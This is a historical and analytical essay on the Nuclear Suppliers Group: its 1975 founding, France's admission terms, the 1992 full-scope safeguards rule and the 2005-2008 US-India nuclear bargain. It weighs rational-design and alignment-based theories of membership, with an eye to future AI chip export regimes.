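# The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the 2008 India waiver and the admission of favoured states to AI compute regimes

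## How nuclear export rules sort states, and why supplier groups restrict membership

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (the Group) is an informal body of 48 governments, with no founding treaty, that sets common guidelines for exporting nuclear material, equipment and technology. Its members, officially called participating governments, adopt the guidelines by consensus, and each applies them through its own export laws.

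The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's nuclear test of May 1974, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main supplier states began meeting in London the next year to tighten their terms of sale. By 2008 the Group had grown from seven governments to 45, and on 6 September it exempted India from its main rule, although India had tested again in 1998 and had never signed the treaty that bars most states from having nuclear weapons. Pakistan was in the same legal position but got no exemption. Both countries have since applied to join the Group, and neither has been admitted.

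Any account of the Group therefore has to explain why India may buy nuclear goods while Pakistan may not, and why India is still not a member despite the support of several of the largest suppliers. The answer also matters for AI, because governments are now deciding which states may obtain the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and some of the states they most want as partners do not fit the rules they would like to write.

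### A legal category fixed by a date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 sorts states by a cut-off date. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China, whose first test came in October 1964. Every other state is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan, both openly armed since 1998, are therefore non-nuclear-weapon states in law, and no further test can change that. In its account of its origins, the Nuclear Suppliers Group attributes India's 1974 nuclear explosion to "a non-nuclear-weapon State" without naming India.

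A state that built nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date can join only by disarming, as South Africa did before it signed in 1991. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states could block. India has not joined, so it has no duties under the treaty, but the treaty limits what its parties can sell to India. Under Article III.2, they may not supply nuclear material, or equipment designed to process it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards.

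Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in civil use. Facility safeguards cover only particular plants or imports. If a state has one imported reactor and one it built itself, inspectors under facility safeguards check the fuel only in the imported one. The state can then use foreign fuel for electricity and its own uranium for weapons without breaking any supplier's contract. Full-scope safeguards close this gap by covering all nuclear material and facilities in the country.

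Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has required full-scope safeguards for sales to any non-nuclear-weapon state. This adds no new obligation for countries such as Japan and Sweden, which already accept these safeguards as non-nuclear-weapon parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India would have to give up its weapons programme to comply, because no state can put all its nuclear material under inspection and go on making bombs. The Group waived the requirement for India in 2008.

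The list of goods these conditions govern is older than the Group. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, treaty consultations led in 1971 to a separate body, the Zangger Committee, which drew up a "trigger list", named because exporting a listed item triggers the demand for safeguards. Under the committee's conditions of supply, the buyer must promise not to use the item for a nuclear explosion, accept IAEA safeguards, and impose the same terms on anyone to whom it re-exports the item. The Group adopted the list and expanded on the conditions in its own guidelines.

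Suppliers worry most about enrichment and reprocessing technology. Enrichment raises the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Most power reactors need 3 to 5% and a bomb needs around 90%, and the same centrifuges can produce both. Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the plutonium can be used in new fuel or in a weapon. A country that buys an enrichment or reprocessing plant gains the means to make bomb material, while one that buys only a reactor still depends on someone else for fuel, and inspectors can monitor what goes in and comes out.

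### Buying, promising and voting

The phrase "letting India in" conflates three kinds of access. An exemption lets a state buy without meeting the usual conditions. Under adherence, a non-member promises to follow the Group's guidelines in its own exports. Membership gives a state a vote in the Group.

| Form of access | May the state buy? | Must it follow the guidelines? | Does it vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
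| Exemption | Yes, within the terms of the exemption | Only if the terms require it | No |
| Adherence | No new right to buy | Yes, by its own promise | No |
| Membership | No new right to buy | Yes | Yes |

A seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group does not by itself entitle a state to buy anything, because the conditions of supply depend on the buyer's safeguards and its status under the NPT. The right to buy also doesn't give a state any say over the rules. India has had an exemption since 2008 and has promised to adhere to the Group's guidelines, but a large part of its later frustration is about not having a vote.

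Because the Group works by consensus, a new member can veto changes to the guidelines and the admission of the next applicant. Suppliers who regret an exemption can decline to sell, but if they regret admitting a state, they still have to negotiate with it.

### Membership as a test of intentions

Political scientists disagree about why governments admit some states to a supplier group and not others. One view is that admission rules solve a practical problem. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) assumes that states deliberately build institutions to further their own goals, so an institution's form should vary with the problem it addresses. It offers a set of conjectures, based on a shared rational-choice framework but not formally derived, and three of them concern membership.

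Conjecture M1 of Koremenos and colleagues reads: "Restrictive membership increases with the severity of the enforcement problem." By an enforcement problem they mean the strength of each participant's incentive to cheat. Nuclear suppliers have an obvious incentive, since a seller can win a contract by asking for fewer inspections than its competitors, and such cheating is harder to contain in a large group. Yet Koremenos and colleagues also give a practical reason for admitting more states, which is that those left out may evade or undermine the rules. This is a serious risk for a group of suppliers, because a state that can export reactors and has made no commitments could sell them without the group's conditions.

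By contrast, conjecture M3 holds that "Inclusive membership increases with the severity of the distribution problem." When states quarrel over who gains most from cooperation, a larger membership weakens the rivalry between any two of them and gives everyone more to trade. Suppliers do compete for contracts, so M3 supports a large group while M1 supports a small one, and neither does much to settle what suppliers should do about India. Koremenos and colleagues accept that their conjectures need not be consistent with one another or apply to every case.

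Conjecture M2 is more useful: "Restrictive membership increases with uncertainty about preferences." Governments often do not know what other governments want, and those governments have reasons to misrepresent it. Koremenos and colleagues, writing three years after India's 1998 nuclear tests, use India as their example and ask whether it tested to aggrandise itself at Pakistan's expense or to defend itself against China. Admission rules can reduce this kind of doubt if joining is burdensome, and more so for a state that intends to break the rules. Economists call such a step a costly signal. If the burden is set so that only cooperative states find joining worthwhile, the result is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which a state's choice reveals whether it is cooperative.

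Their examples are the World Trade Organization (WTO), which makes applicants change domestic economic rules, and NATO, which requires political and military reforms before entry. Conversely, they write, "When the price of membership is too low, membership is not informative." They apply the same reasoning to inspections, saying that a state's willingness to admit IAEA inspectors is useful information about its goals even before the inspectors find anything.

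Suppose, for illustration, that access to nuclear trade is worth 10 to any buyer, and suppliers attach conditions to it. The conditions impose a burden of 4 on a peaceful state, through intrusion and paperwork, and 15 on a state planning misuse, because they would prevent that misuse. The suppliers cannot tell which kind of state they are facing, but they estimate a 70% chance that it is peaceful.

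With the conditions in place, the peaceful state gains 10 − 4 = 6 and accepts. The state planning misuse would get 10 − 15 = −5, so it declines. Only a peaceful state accepts, so acceptance raises the suppliers' belief that the state is peaceful from 70% to 100%. Without the conditions, both kinds of state gain 10 and accept, so the suppliers learn nothing from acceptance. By Bayes' rule, their belief stays at 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3) = 70%.

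Softening the conditions can make them useless as a test. If the costs in the example are halved, to 2 and 7.5, both states accept, and the suppliers learn nothing about which one plans misuse. The screen works only while the cost to that state stays above 10, so the suppliers must reduce the original severity by less than a third. Making access more valuable has the same effect. If it were worth 20, both states would accept even the full conditions. Real governments do not come in two types with known costs, but with them too, a small concession can remove most of what a condition would have revealed.

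The NPT itself is an imperfect screen. Koremenos and colleagues call refusal to sign a strong and clear signal, and observe that states unwilling to commit generally stay out rather than sign and disobey. India and Pakistan fit this pattern, but Iraq was a party to the treaty and ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Signing had done little to hinder the programme because safeguards at the time concentrated on the sites that governments declared.

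India presents a different problem, because suppliers already knew by 2008 that it had nuclear weapons. They did not know whether it would conduct more nuclear tests, or whether sensitive technology sold to India would reach third countries. They could not learn either by demanding full-scope safeguards. An Indian government that had stopped testing for good and guarded its technology carefully would have refused as firmly as one with the opposite intentions, since both would have wanted to keep the arsenal.

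An automatic end to all nuclear trade after another test, by contrast, would bear on the remaining doubt, because a government considering a test would lose a great deal by accepting it, while one with no test in mind would lose almost nothing. M2 therefore implies that the Group could drop its main rule for India and still screen states, provided the conditions attached to the exemption were as demanding as the rule.

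Rational design also accounts for exemptions. Koremenos and colleagues describe "adaptive" flexibility, which isolates an awkward case so that the general rules can survive it. The standard example is the escape clause in a trade agreement. An exemption for one named country has the same form, though escape clauses relieve members under strain and India was an outsider seeking to buy. The comparison also hides a drawback. The same article classes the NPT's promise of peaceful nuclear technology as a side payment to states that agree to forgo nuclear weapons. An exemption gives India that technology without requiring it to forgo the weapons, and every state that did forgo them can see this.

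On this account, membership should be harder to get than an exemption, because each member has a veto. States can tolerate uncertainty about what a newcomer wants if they can outvote it, but in the Group they cannot. Another of the account's conjectures is that any one state's control over an institution shrinks as the number of participants rises. The Group has not developed that way. It has grown from seven governments to 48, and each can still block a decision.

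### Membership as a favour to friends

*Discriminatory Clubs* (Davis 2023) argues that states use international organisations as social clubs, favouring friends and shutting out rivals, rather than admitting members mainly for their fitness for the task. Christina Davis, a political scientist at Harvard, assembled data on the membership provisions of more than three hundred organisations. Friendship here means strategic alignment (Davis calls it geopolitical alignment), the closeness of a state's foreign and security policy to that of the members, above all a leading member. *Members Only*, Genieser's interview with Davis, likens such organisations to a golf club with hidden rules and sponsors, rather than a soccer team that picks players on performance.

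*Who Joins the Club?* (Davis 2025), a later summary of the book, argues that founders often leave the entry rules vague on purpose. Vague rules let members admit an ally on easy terms and ask more of a rival. As Cold War allies, Japan and South Korea had help joining the postwar trade regime, while the Soviet Union and China stayed outside for decades.

*The forces of attraction* (Davis and Pratt 2020), the article behind one of the book's statistical chapters, gives two reasons for governments to consider security in bodies that deal with tariffs or commodities. Economic gains add to military strength, so a state would rather see them go to its allies. A powerful state can also offer membership in exchange for cooperation on security. The article adds that easy entry can serve as a bribe to "critical swing states", countries that are not allies and might side with either camp. India has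 no alliance treaty with the United States, so "swing state" describes its position in 2008 better than "ally" does.

Their evidence covers 231 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014. They recorded whether each state was a member of each organisation in each year, which gave them 570,695 observations. They left out organisations that admit anyone who applies, and pairings of regional bodies with states outside the region, leaving cases in which members had a choice. States were members in 36.9% of the observations. They then used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to relate membership to alliances while holding constant trade ties, wealth, type of government, past armed disputes, distance and other factors.

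When the share of existing members allied with a state rose by one standard deviation, from about 15% to about 42%, the state's probability of membership rose by some six percentage points. An alliance with the organisation's largest economy raised it by twelve points, about as much as adding alliances with half of the other members. Davis and Pratt also fitted a mixture model, which treats each decision as a blend of two processes and estimates the weight of each. When they averaged ties over all members, 44.1% of decisions fitted the security account and 55.9% the trade account. When they looked only at ties with the leading state, the security share rose to 56.0%.

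Davis calls alignment the main predictor of membership, ahead of economic policy performance or quality of government. These figures qualify that summary somewhat, because alignment and trade ties are closer in predictive strength. Which of the two predicts membership better depends on whose friendship one measures.

Such data also offer mostly correlations, as Davis and Pratt acknowledge. Their best attempt to go beyond correlation examines 68 states that gained or lost at least ten alliances in a single year. In the five years after that change, these states were more likely to enter organisations that included their new allies and less likely to enter those that included their former allies. This makes it harder to argue that joint membership simply produces alliances, but it does not show that security explains who joins. Stone (2023), reviewing *Discriminatory Clubs*, points out that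 alliances go together with shared values, economic systems and culture, any of which might explain the pattern.

Stone also points out that for most organisations the data show who joined but not who applied, so a group that rejects outsiders looks the same as one to which outsiders never apply. The trade regime is an exception, and Davis and Wilf, in *Joining the Club*, could study how long states took to apply separately from how long their accession took. They concluded that political ties determine who joins more than the gains from trade policy do. The problem does not arise for India and Pakistan, because both have applied openly.

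It is unclear how far the estimates apply to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is not in the sample of economic organisations with a public charter. Two side results point in opposite directions. Davis and Pratt found that the effect of alliances was more than twice as large in security organisations as in economic ones, but smaller where entry needs a supermajority or unanimous consent, and the Group decides by consensus. A plausible reading is that friendship with one powerful member helps an applicant a lot when that member can carry a vote, and much less when any of 47 others can block admission.

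### What the two accounts predict for a valued rule-breaker

If a state fails the entry rule but a leading member badly wants it as a partner, then on the rational-design account the members should insist on conditions that would deter a state with bad intentions. They may replace a condition that does not suit the case, but the replacement should also deter such a state. Any other state willing to accept the same obligations should get the same terms, whoever its friends are.

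Davis's account implies that the leading member would press the group to relax its rule for a partner, with lighter conditions for more strategically valuable partners. A state in the same position but without a sponsor would be held to the rule. Other powerful members have friends and rivals too, so they would probably obstruct the favoured state or demand the same favour for a client of their own.

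The accounts partly overlap. Davis describes alignment as how leaders choose "whom to trust", and if a friendly foreign policy is evidence of good intentions, then favouring friends is a crude form of screening. But the evidence has to concern the relevant intentions. India and the United States both worry about China, which is a reason to expect cooperation in Asia but a poor guide to whether an Indian government would test another weapon.

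Pakistan's exclusion does not decide between the two explanations either. In 2004 the world learned that A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, had run a network supplying the nuclear weapons programmes of Iran, Libya and North Korea. A supplier would have turned Pakistan down on that record whether it cared only about onward transfers or only about pleasing Washington. The conditions other governments sought in the bargaining over India, and which of them survived American pressure, are more telling. So is whether anyone has since offered Pakistan terms on which it too could buy.

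## The founding of the Group and the admission of France, 1974 to 1992

### A Canadian reactor and American heavy water

India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a reactor it had received as foreign aid. Canada agreed to provide the reactor in April 1956 under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid programme for Asia. According to *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's description of the agreement, Canada covered the external costs of design, manufacture and supervision, while India contributed the site, local labour and materials. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. It made a similar promise to the United States that year in return for heavy water, which slows neutrons but absorbs very few of them, so a reactor can run on natural uranium. Some of the neutrons turn uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium, and from 1964 India had its own reprocessing plant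 to extract it.

Neither supplier had a reliable way to check the promise. Stewart's *Finally a functional regime* (2025), a history based largely on British archives, states that the reactor, known as CIRUS, had no safeguards, partly because Canada agreed to the transfer before the IAEA existed. But the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified American records, describes the safeguards on both the reactor and the heavy water as weak. On either account, India could reprocess the spent fuel.

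The three governments also disagreed about what India had promised. India held that a nuclear explosion could be a peaceful use of atomic energy. In 1970 the State Department told India in writing that it would not regard explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful, whatever their purpose. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable from the day of the test, Schneider (1974) reported that India had never accepted the American interpretation. Schneider also reviewed India's public statements about its nuclear policy and found no deceit in them.

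On 18 May 1974 India exploded a plutonium device under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Raja Ramanna, who had led the design work, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb. Canada responded by cutting off reactor fuel and equipment. The Soviet Union then filled the gap, according to the National Security Archive, so a supplier acting alone could punish India only until another replaced it.

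### Why the Zangger Committee could not respond

American officials were already looking for a way to coordinate suppliers before the test gave the idea political force. On 25 March 1974 the *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), from the National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee, recommended talks with other exporters about limits on enrichment and reprocessing technology. The committee expected such limits to cost American companies little, because common terms would stop competitors from winning orders with looser ones.

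The Group's founders could not simply hand the problem to the Zangger Committee, which had drawn up the trigger list. Its members had set out to interpret Article III.2 of the NPT, which covers nuclear material and equipment but does not mention technology, meaning the designs and know-how for building a plant. A company could therefore sell the plans of an enrichment plant without exporting anything on the list.

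France was the larger obstacle. It had tested a bomb in 1960 and could have joined the NPT as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, but it regarded the treaty as discriminatory and refused to sign, so it also stayed outside the Zangger Committee. American officials worried that the committee's members would abandon their list if France could undercut them by selling the same items without safeguards. Charles Van Doren, an American arms control official, told the British that the committee's link to the NPT made it unacceptable to France, and that it might have been wiser to draft the committee's conclusions without that link.

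France was also becoming a more important competitor. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, reports that France's share of nuclear plants exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5% in 1965–69 to 18% in 1975–79, while West Germany's rose from 7.5% to 20%. Both countries' nuclear industries needed foreign orders, and the 1973 oil price shock had made nuclear power attractive to many more buyers.

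### The assurances to France

Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, decided at a staff meeting on 2 August 1974 to go ahead with a suppliers' project. But he and President Nixon had been dismissive of the NPT, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Kissinger told his staff that any new nuclear power would threaten fifty other countries before it threatened the United States, so other governments should share the work.

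Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states and a larger, publicised conference. He chose the small meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage and more likely to reach agreement. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was not yet a major exporter but could become one, and it had co-sponsored the NPT. Because it would be the only communist government present, American officials planned to reassure Moscow that the seven were the start of a larger group that could later include its allies.

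The American invitation listed five possible rules. Suppliers would sell to non-nuclear-weapon states only under agreements on peaceful use and with IAEA safeguards. They would show special restraint over weapons-grade material and over enrichment and reprocessing, require physical protection against theft, and perhaps set strict conditions for sales to unstable regions.

By late December Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend, but Japan had not replied. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, so its attendance depended on France's. A French refusal would probably have ended the project.

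French diplomats feared that the developing world would see France as part of a cartel of nuclear "haves", and that the other suppliers would isolate them in negotiations and press them into policies they disliked. But French policy was already changing. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, elected president in May 1974, took proliferation more seriously than his Gaullist predecessors had. As Sarkar explains, Gaullists thought that a world with more nuclear powers would weaken the superpowers and give middle powers such as France more freedom to act. Giscard told President Ford in December 1974 that he shared American concerns, but his prime minister, Jacques Chirac, and the French Atomic Energy Commission still favoured an active export policy.

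In April 1975 the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, set out France's conditions for attending the suppliers' meeting. Kissinger's reply is in the State Department's *Exploratory Meeting of Nuclear Suppliers* (1975), a secret telegram to the embassy in Paris. He agreed that the suppliers would seek understandings "by common agreement", without pressuring individual governments, and that their meetings would be confidential and informal, with no formal institution to enforce decisions. He also fully accepted that the others should not discriminate against France for staying outside the NPT.

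Kissinger conceded only that decisions should not be retroactive for existing contracts "as a general rule", and said some situations might deserve special consideration. This reservation gave the other suppliers little, because applying a decision to an existing contract would need common agreement, and France could block that just as it could block a new rule. Kissinger also wrote that there could be provisions for exceptions to the suppliers' commitments, or for release from them, so the possibility of exemptions dates from the Group's founding.

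The seven governments met in London later that month. Three of them were outside the NPT. West Germany and Japan had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, while France had not signed and did not intend to join. The other founders did not set France a demanding entry condition of the kind Koremenos and colleagues describe, because they needed the arrangement to cover French exports more than they needed proof of France's intentions.

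### Guidelines without full-scope safeguards

The French terms had their greatest effect on the question of how much of a buyer's nuclear programme suppliers should insist on inspecting. Suppose again that a country has one imported reactor and one it built itself, and that it also reprocesses the imported reactor's fuel in a plant of its own. Under "project safeguards", a form of facility safeguards, inspectors cover only the imported reactor. A broader approach used what negotiators called the contamination principle. In the version Britain explored in August 1975, safeguards would spread to any facility that safeguarded material passed through, including the reprocessing plant. Only full-scope safeguards would also cover the second reactor and its fuel.

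Canada, whose reactor India had used, argued hardest for full-scope safeguards. France, which had not joined the NPT, answered that these were "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on states outside the treaty. *French-U.S. Consultations on Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (U.S. Embassy London, 1975) records that in talks with the Americans that September, the French offered a narrower form of the contamination principle, with safeguards on any material produced in an exported facility. They claimed this would be practically equivalent to the Canadian proposal, but if a buyer built a second reactor itself, that reactor and its plutonium would remain outside inspection.

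Before the September meeting, British officials counted four of the seven suppliers in favour of full-scope safeguards and expected two more to follow if France did. A majority vote would have carried the rule, but it might also have driven out France, which would have gone on selling on its own terms, and West Germany had tied its participation to France's. Kissinger did not back Canada because he did not want to lose the understanding that had brought France in, even though the original American proposals had contained the substance of full-scope safeguards. The British tried a compromise that satisfied nobody. France agreed only that the suppliers could consider the matter again.

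The seven settled the guidelines in November 1975. A buyer had to promise to place supplied items under IAEA safeguards, to protect them physically, and not to use them for any nuclear explosion. It also had to give assurances about passing them on to others. A buyer of an enrichment plant could not enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent. The trigger list now included technology as well as equipment. The suppliers promised only "restraint" in enrichment and reprocessing exports, and rejected an American proposal to require supplier involvement in such plants.

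These terms would have blocked the route India took in 1974, because they ruled out all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, and required inspection of supplied reactors. But they did not stop a country from learning on imported equipment and then building its own, and George Vest, the American official who ran the negotiations, told Kissinger so. They also left France's contract to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant and West Germany's nuclear deal with Brazil to talks between governments.

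France became more restrained in its nuclear exports while it had a seat and a veto in the Group. In 1976 Giscard created a council on nuclear exports that had to approve the Atomic Energy Commission's foreign deals, partly to bring French policy into line with the new guidelines. France later declared that it would authorise no more sales of reprocessing plants. The Group's influence does not fully explain these changes, since Chirac's resignation in August 1976 had removed the main opponent of restraint from the government.

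### Who else was invited

The suppliers agreed in November 1975 to enlarge the Group in two steps. They looked first at countries that had asked to join, that exported or could export nuclear goods, or that were likely to share the Group's aims. Stewart writes that they then invited seven more states but names only six: Italy, Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The National Security Archive lists Poland as the seventh, but Stewart dates Poland's invitation to June 1976, together with Switzerland's. The seven founders, the six states Stewart names, Poland and Switzerland make fifteen, which matches the number of governments that later sent the guidelines to the IAEA for publication.

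The reasons for admitting new members varied by country. Britain wanted the Netherlands admitted quickly because the two countries, with West Germany, owned URENCO, a consortium that enriched uranium by centrifuge. American officials supported this but worried that the Dutch would insist on selling enrichment technology only to NPT parties, a condition France would not accept. The Americans had also envisaged a core group that Soviet allies could join, and East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland did so.

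Australia had a friendly government and a case for membership as a supplier of uranium. The Group decided not to invite it because the members did not want to apply the same criterion to South Africa, Niger and Gabon, which also exported uranium.

The United States was hesitant about Brazil, partly because it was already pressing the Brazilians on non-proliferation in separate talks and did not want the Soviet Union to observe them. Switzerland received an invitation but chose to put off joining until it had ratified the NPT. The Group did not require ratification, and one of its most important members had rejected the treaty altogether.

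These decisions only partly fit Davis's account of a club that favours friends. The founders included the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, and passed over Australia, an American ally. Davis's account better explains the admission of the Soviet allies, since a powerful member got seats for governments close to it. Export capacity mattered more at the start, when a supplier left out of the Group could have undercut everyone else. As the Group grew, its members increasingly considered who else an invitation would oblige them to admit, and who would then hear their discussions.

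In November 1975 the members also discussed inviting developing "customer" countries, which they expected could include India and Pakistan, but made no decision. Admitting customers would have weakened the charge that the Group was a cartel. But because the Group decided by common agreement, India, if admitted, could have blocked any condition directed at buyers like itself.

### The years without meetings

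When Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, the United States dropped Kissinger's caution and pressed for full-scope safeguards. Most members supported this, but France and West Germany still refused. The French spoke of leaving the Group or opposing further meetings, arguing that it had achieved its purpose. Carter's own priority was to stop reprocessing at home and abroad, and he moved that debate to a new international study of the nuclear fuel cycle in which buyers could take part. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of Carter's non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had kicked full-scope safeguards "into the long grass".

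The Group held its last full meeting of the decade on 20 and 21 September 1977 and agreed to publish its guidelines. The State Department had been reluctant to publish them, partly because they did not require full-scope safeguards, but secrecy was feeding suspicion in the developing world. The IAEA issued the guidelines in February 1978 as an information circular, INFCIRC/254. A working group met once more that year, and the Group did not meet again until March 1991.

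Stewart argues that this gap did real harm, citing mainly the case of Pakistan. Pakistan lost the French reprocessing plant after heavy American pressure on Paris, but by then it was pursuing a bomb through enrichment. A. Q. Khan had obtained URENCO's centrifuge designs and was buying parts from the consortium's European suppliers. Many of the parts were dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses as well as nuclear ones, and the trigger list did not cover them.

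One such item was the inverter, a device that changes the frequency of an electrical supply. Factories use inverters to control motors, and a gas centrifuge needs a high-frequency type to spin its rotor fast enough. When British officials learned that Pakistan was buying inverters, they had to decide whether to control a product that British companies sold mostly for harmless purposes. In October 1978 an official in the Department of Trade reluctantly accepted controls and asked that Britain persuade other producers to follow. Britain approached five governments whose companies it believed made inverters and six more whose companies might, but Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

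Stewart thinks the Group would have been a key forum for coordinating such controls if it had kept meeting. This is plausible, but his evidence also gives reasons to doubt it. British officials avoided the Group partly because the Soviet Union was a member and might exploit the issue to draw Pakistan closer, and partly because France preferred informal approaches. Both objections would still have applied if the Group had met every year. Two of the governments Britain approached, Australia and Austria, were not members.

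Sources also differ on when the purchases were discovered. Stewart writes that Britain first learned of them in 1976, when the Group was still meeting and its members had discussed dual-use goods without seriously trying to control them. The National Security Archive dates the discovery to 1978 and 1979. The lack of a forum is a better explanation for the slow response if the later date is right, because in 1976 the members had a forum and did not use it to control such goods.

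In 1981 Britain proposed controls on centrifuge components in the Zangger Committee instead. Britain argued that the committee, the older body, was less open to the charge of discrimination because it had more members and drew its authority from the NPT. The same link to the treaty had ruled the committee out in 1974. But the controls it adopted were narrow, because it could interpret only what the treaty covered, which was items specially designed for nuclear use.

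Iraq exposed the same weakness on a larger scale. Its buyers also relied heavily on dual-use goods, and the discovery of its secret programme shocked suppliers into acting together. Iraq had already accepted full-scope safeguards, so requiring them would not have stopped it from buying. Its case supported controls on dual-use exports and better inspections, but the shock also made it politically possible for the Group to settle its old dispute about countries outside the treaty.

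### The rule of 1992

The Netherlands invited the members to The Hague in March 1991. Before the meeting, the Soviet representative to the IAEA told the British that the Group should not return in its old form and should take in major customers such as India. The Soviet government was less insistent. It regretted the absence of emerging suppliers but welcomed the meeting. The idea of including India had also come up in 1975, and both times the members went ahead without India.

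By March 1991 France had let other governments know that it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards, which removed an obstacle that had stood since 1975, and that it was reconsidering the NPT. In June it announced that it would sign. Staying out of the treaty had made sense as a gesture of independence during the Cold War, but afterwards it weakened French credibility on disarmament. The United States had required full-scope safeguards under its own law since 1978, and Germany had also adopted the requirement, so for many members the change mainly bound their competitors to terms that the members already applied.

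The Group met in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992 and made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state. France was still legally outside the NPT at the time. Its decision to join had been enough to end its objection to the rule, but it did not formally join until August.

The members allowed two exceptions. They could still supply an unsafeguarded programme on safety grounds, and they could honour contracts agreed before the rule took effect, although they were expected to bring these into line as soon as possible. The second exception, a form of grandfathering, followed from the assurance on retroactivity that France had obtained in 1975. Members could no longer sign a new reactor contract with India or Pakistan unless the sale fell under one of these exceptions.

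The Group also adopted a separate regime for dual-use goods and agreed to meet at least once a year and to tell one another when they refused a licence. By then, governments wanted to control who could join. A British letter written before the Warsaw meeting, filed as *Pages 43-44 from FCO 177-695*, reports that 27 nations had agreed on the dual-use arrangements and that a memorandum would let subscribing governments block the participation of undesirable ones. The promise of common agreement, which in 1975 had protected a reluctant supplier from rules it disliked, now also let any member keep an applicant out.

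The French case is an imperfect precedent for India. Both were nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, and both called the treaty discriminatory. But France could join as a recognised nuclear-weapon state whenever it chose, and eventually did, while the treaty's 1967 cut-off date prevents India from doing the same. France was also a large exporter, and the arrangement would have failed without it, whereas India in 1974 was a customer whose consent the suppliers did not need.

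Consensus also protects whatever rule is already in force. For seventeen years it let France keep a requirement for full-scope safeguards out of the guidelines. Once the Group adopted the requirement, any member could block its removal, so India's exemption in 2008 needed the assent of every government in the Group. Kissinger had conceded the veto to bring in France, which was then outside the NPT, and it has since kept India, also outside the treaty, from becoming a member.

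## The bargain between the United States and India, 2005 to 2008

### What the two leaders promised

President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced their nuclear bargain in Washington on 18 July 2005. Their officials were still changing the text that morning, and at noon Burns and Green would not yet discuss its details with reporters (*Press Briefing on the President's Meeting with Prime Minister Singh of India*, 2005). The administration had not consulted Congress or the other members of the Group, although the bargain needed the consent of both.

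In the White House's *Joint Statement Between President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005), Bush promised to seek changes in American law and to work with allies to adjust international rules, so that India could have "full civil nuclear energy cooperation". The State Department later said this meant fuel, reactors and most other civil technology, but not enrichment or reprocessing. Bush called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" and said it should have the same benefits as other such states. The NPT has no such category, but the phrase let Bush offer India much of what a recognised nuclear-weapon state enjoys without claiming that India was one.

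In return, Singh made promises that mostly restated existing policy. Robert Einhorn, a former assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, reviewed them in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S.-India Atomic Energy Cooperation* (2006). The table largely follows his account.

| India's promise | New in July 2005? |
|---|---|
| Separate civil from military nuclear facilities and declare the civil ones to the IAEA | Yes |
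| Accept safeguards on the civil facilities | Yes, beyond the imported reactors, where India had no choice |
| Sign an additional protocol for the civil facilities | Yes, but with no access to the weapons programme |
| Continue its moratorium on nuclear tests | No, Indian policy since 1998 |
| Work for a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons | No, India already supported one |
| Keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lack it | No, already Indian practice |
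| Tighten its export controls by law | No, India had already committed itself to this |
| Follow the guidelines of the Group and of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar body for missiles | No, India already planned to do so |

Ashley Tellis, who had helped formulate the agreement at the State Department, replied that it turned voluntary restraint into a binding international duty. This describes the safeguards fairly but fits the test moratorium less well, because the joint statement calls the moratorium "unilateral", and a government can end a unilateral policy without breaking a treaty.

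### Why the United States made the offer

American officials consistently put partnership with India first among their reasons for the deal. Rice (2006), in *The U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, told senators that the initiative would "first and foremost" deepen the strategic partnership, and then listed energy, the environment, American jobs and non-proliferation. The same order appears in Scoop's *U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative* (2008), a news site's copy of an American government fact sheet. Even the under secretary of state for arms control, Joseph (2005), in *Prepared Remarks of Robert G. Joseph*, began his case by saying that a broad strategic partnership with India was in America's national security interest.

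Officials were more guarded about China. Ashton Carter, a former Pentagon official then at Harvard, argued in *Assessing the India Deal* (2006) that the United States should above all expect India to serve as a possible counterweight to China. He added that neither government would want to say so in public, since both were trying to improve relations with Beijing. Tellis denied that the aim was containment, but he also described the policy as "shaping" Asia to suit American interests by strengthening its democratic powers, which is hard to separate from a concern with China. Robert Gallucci, a former American negotiator with North Korea who opposed the deal, also thought uncertainty about China was part of the calculation.

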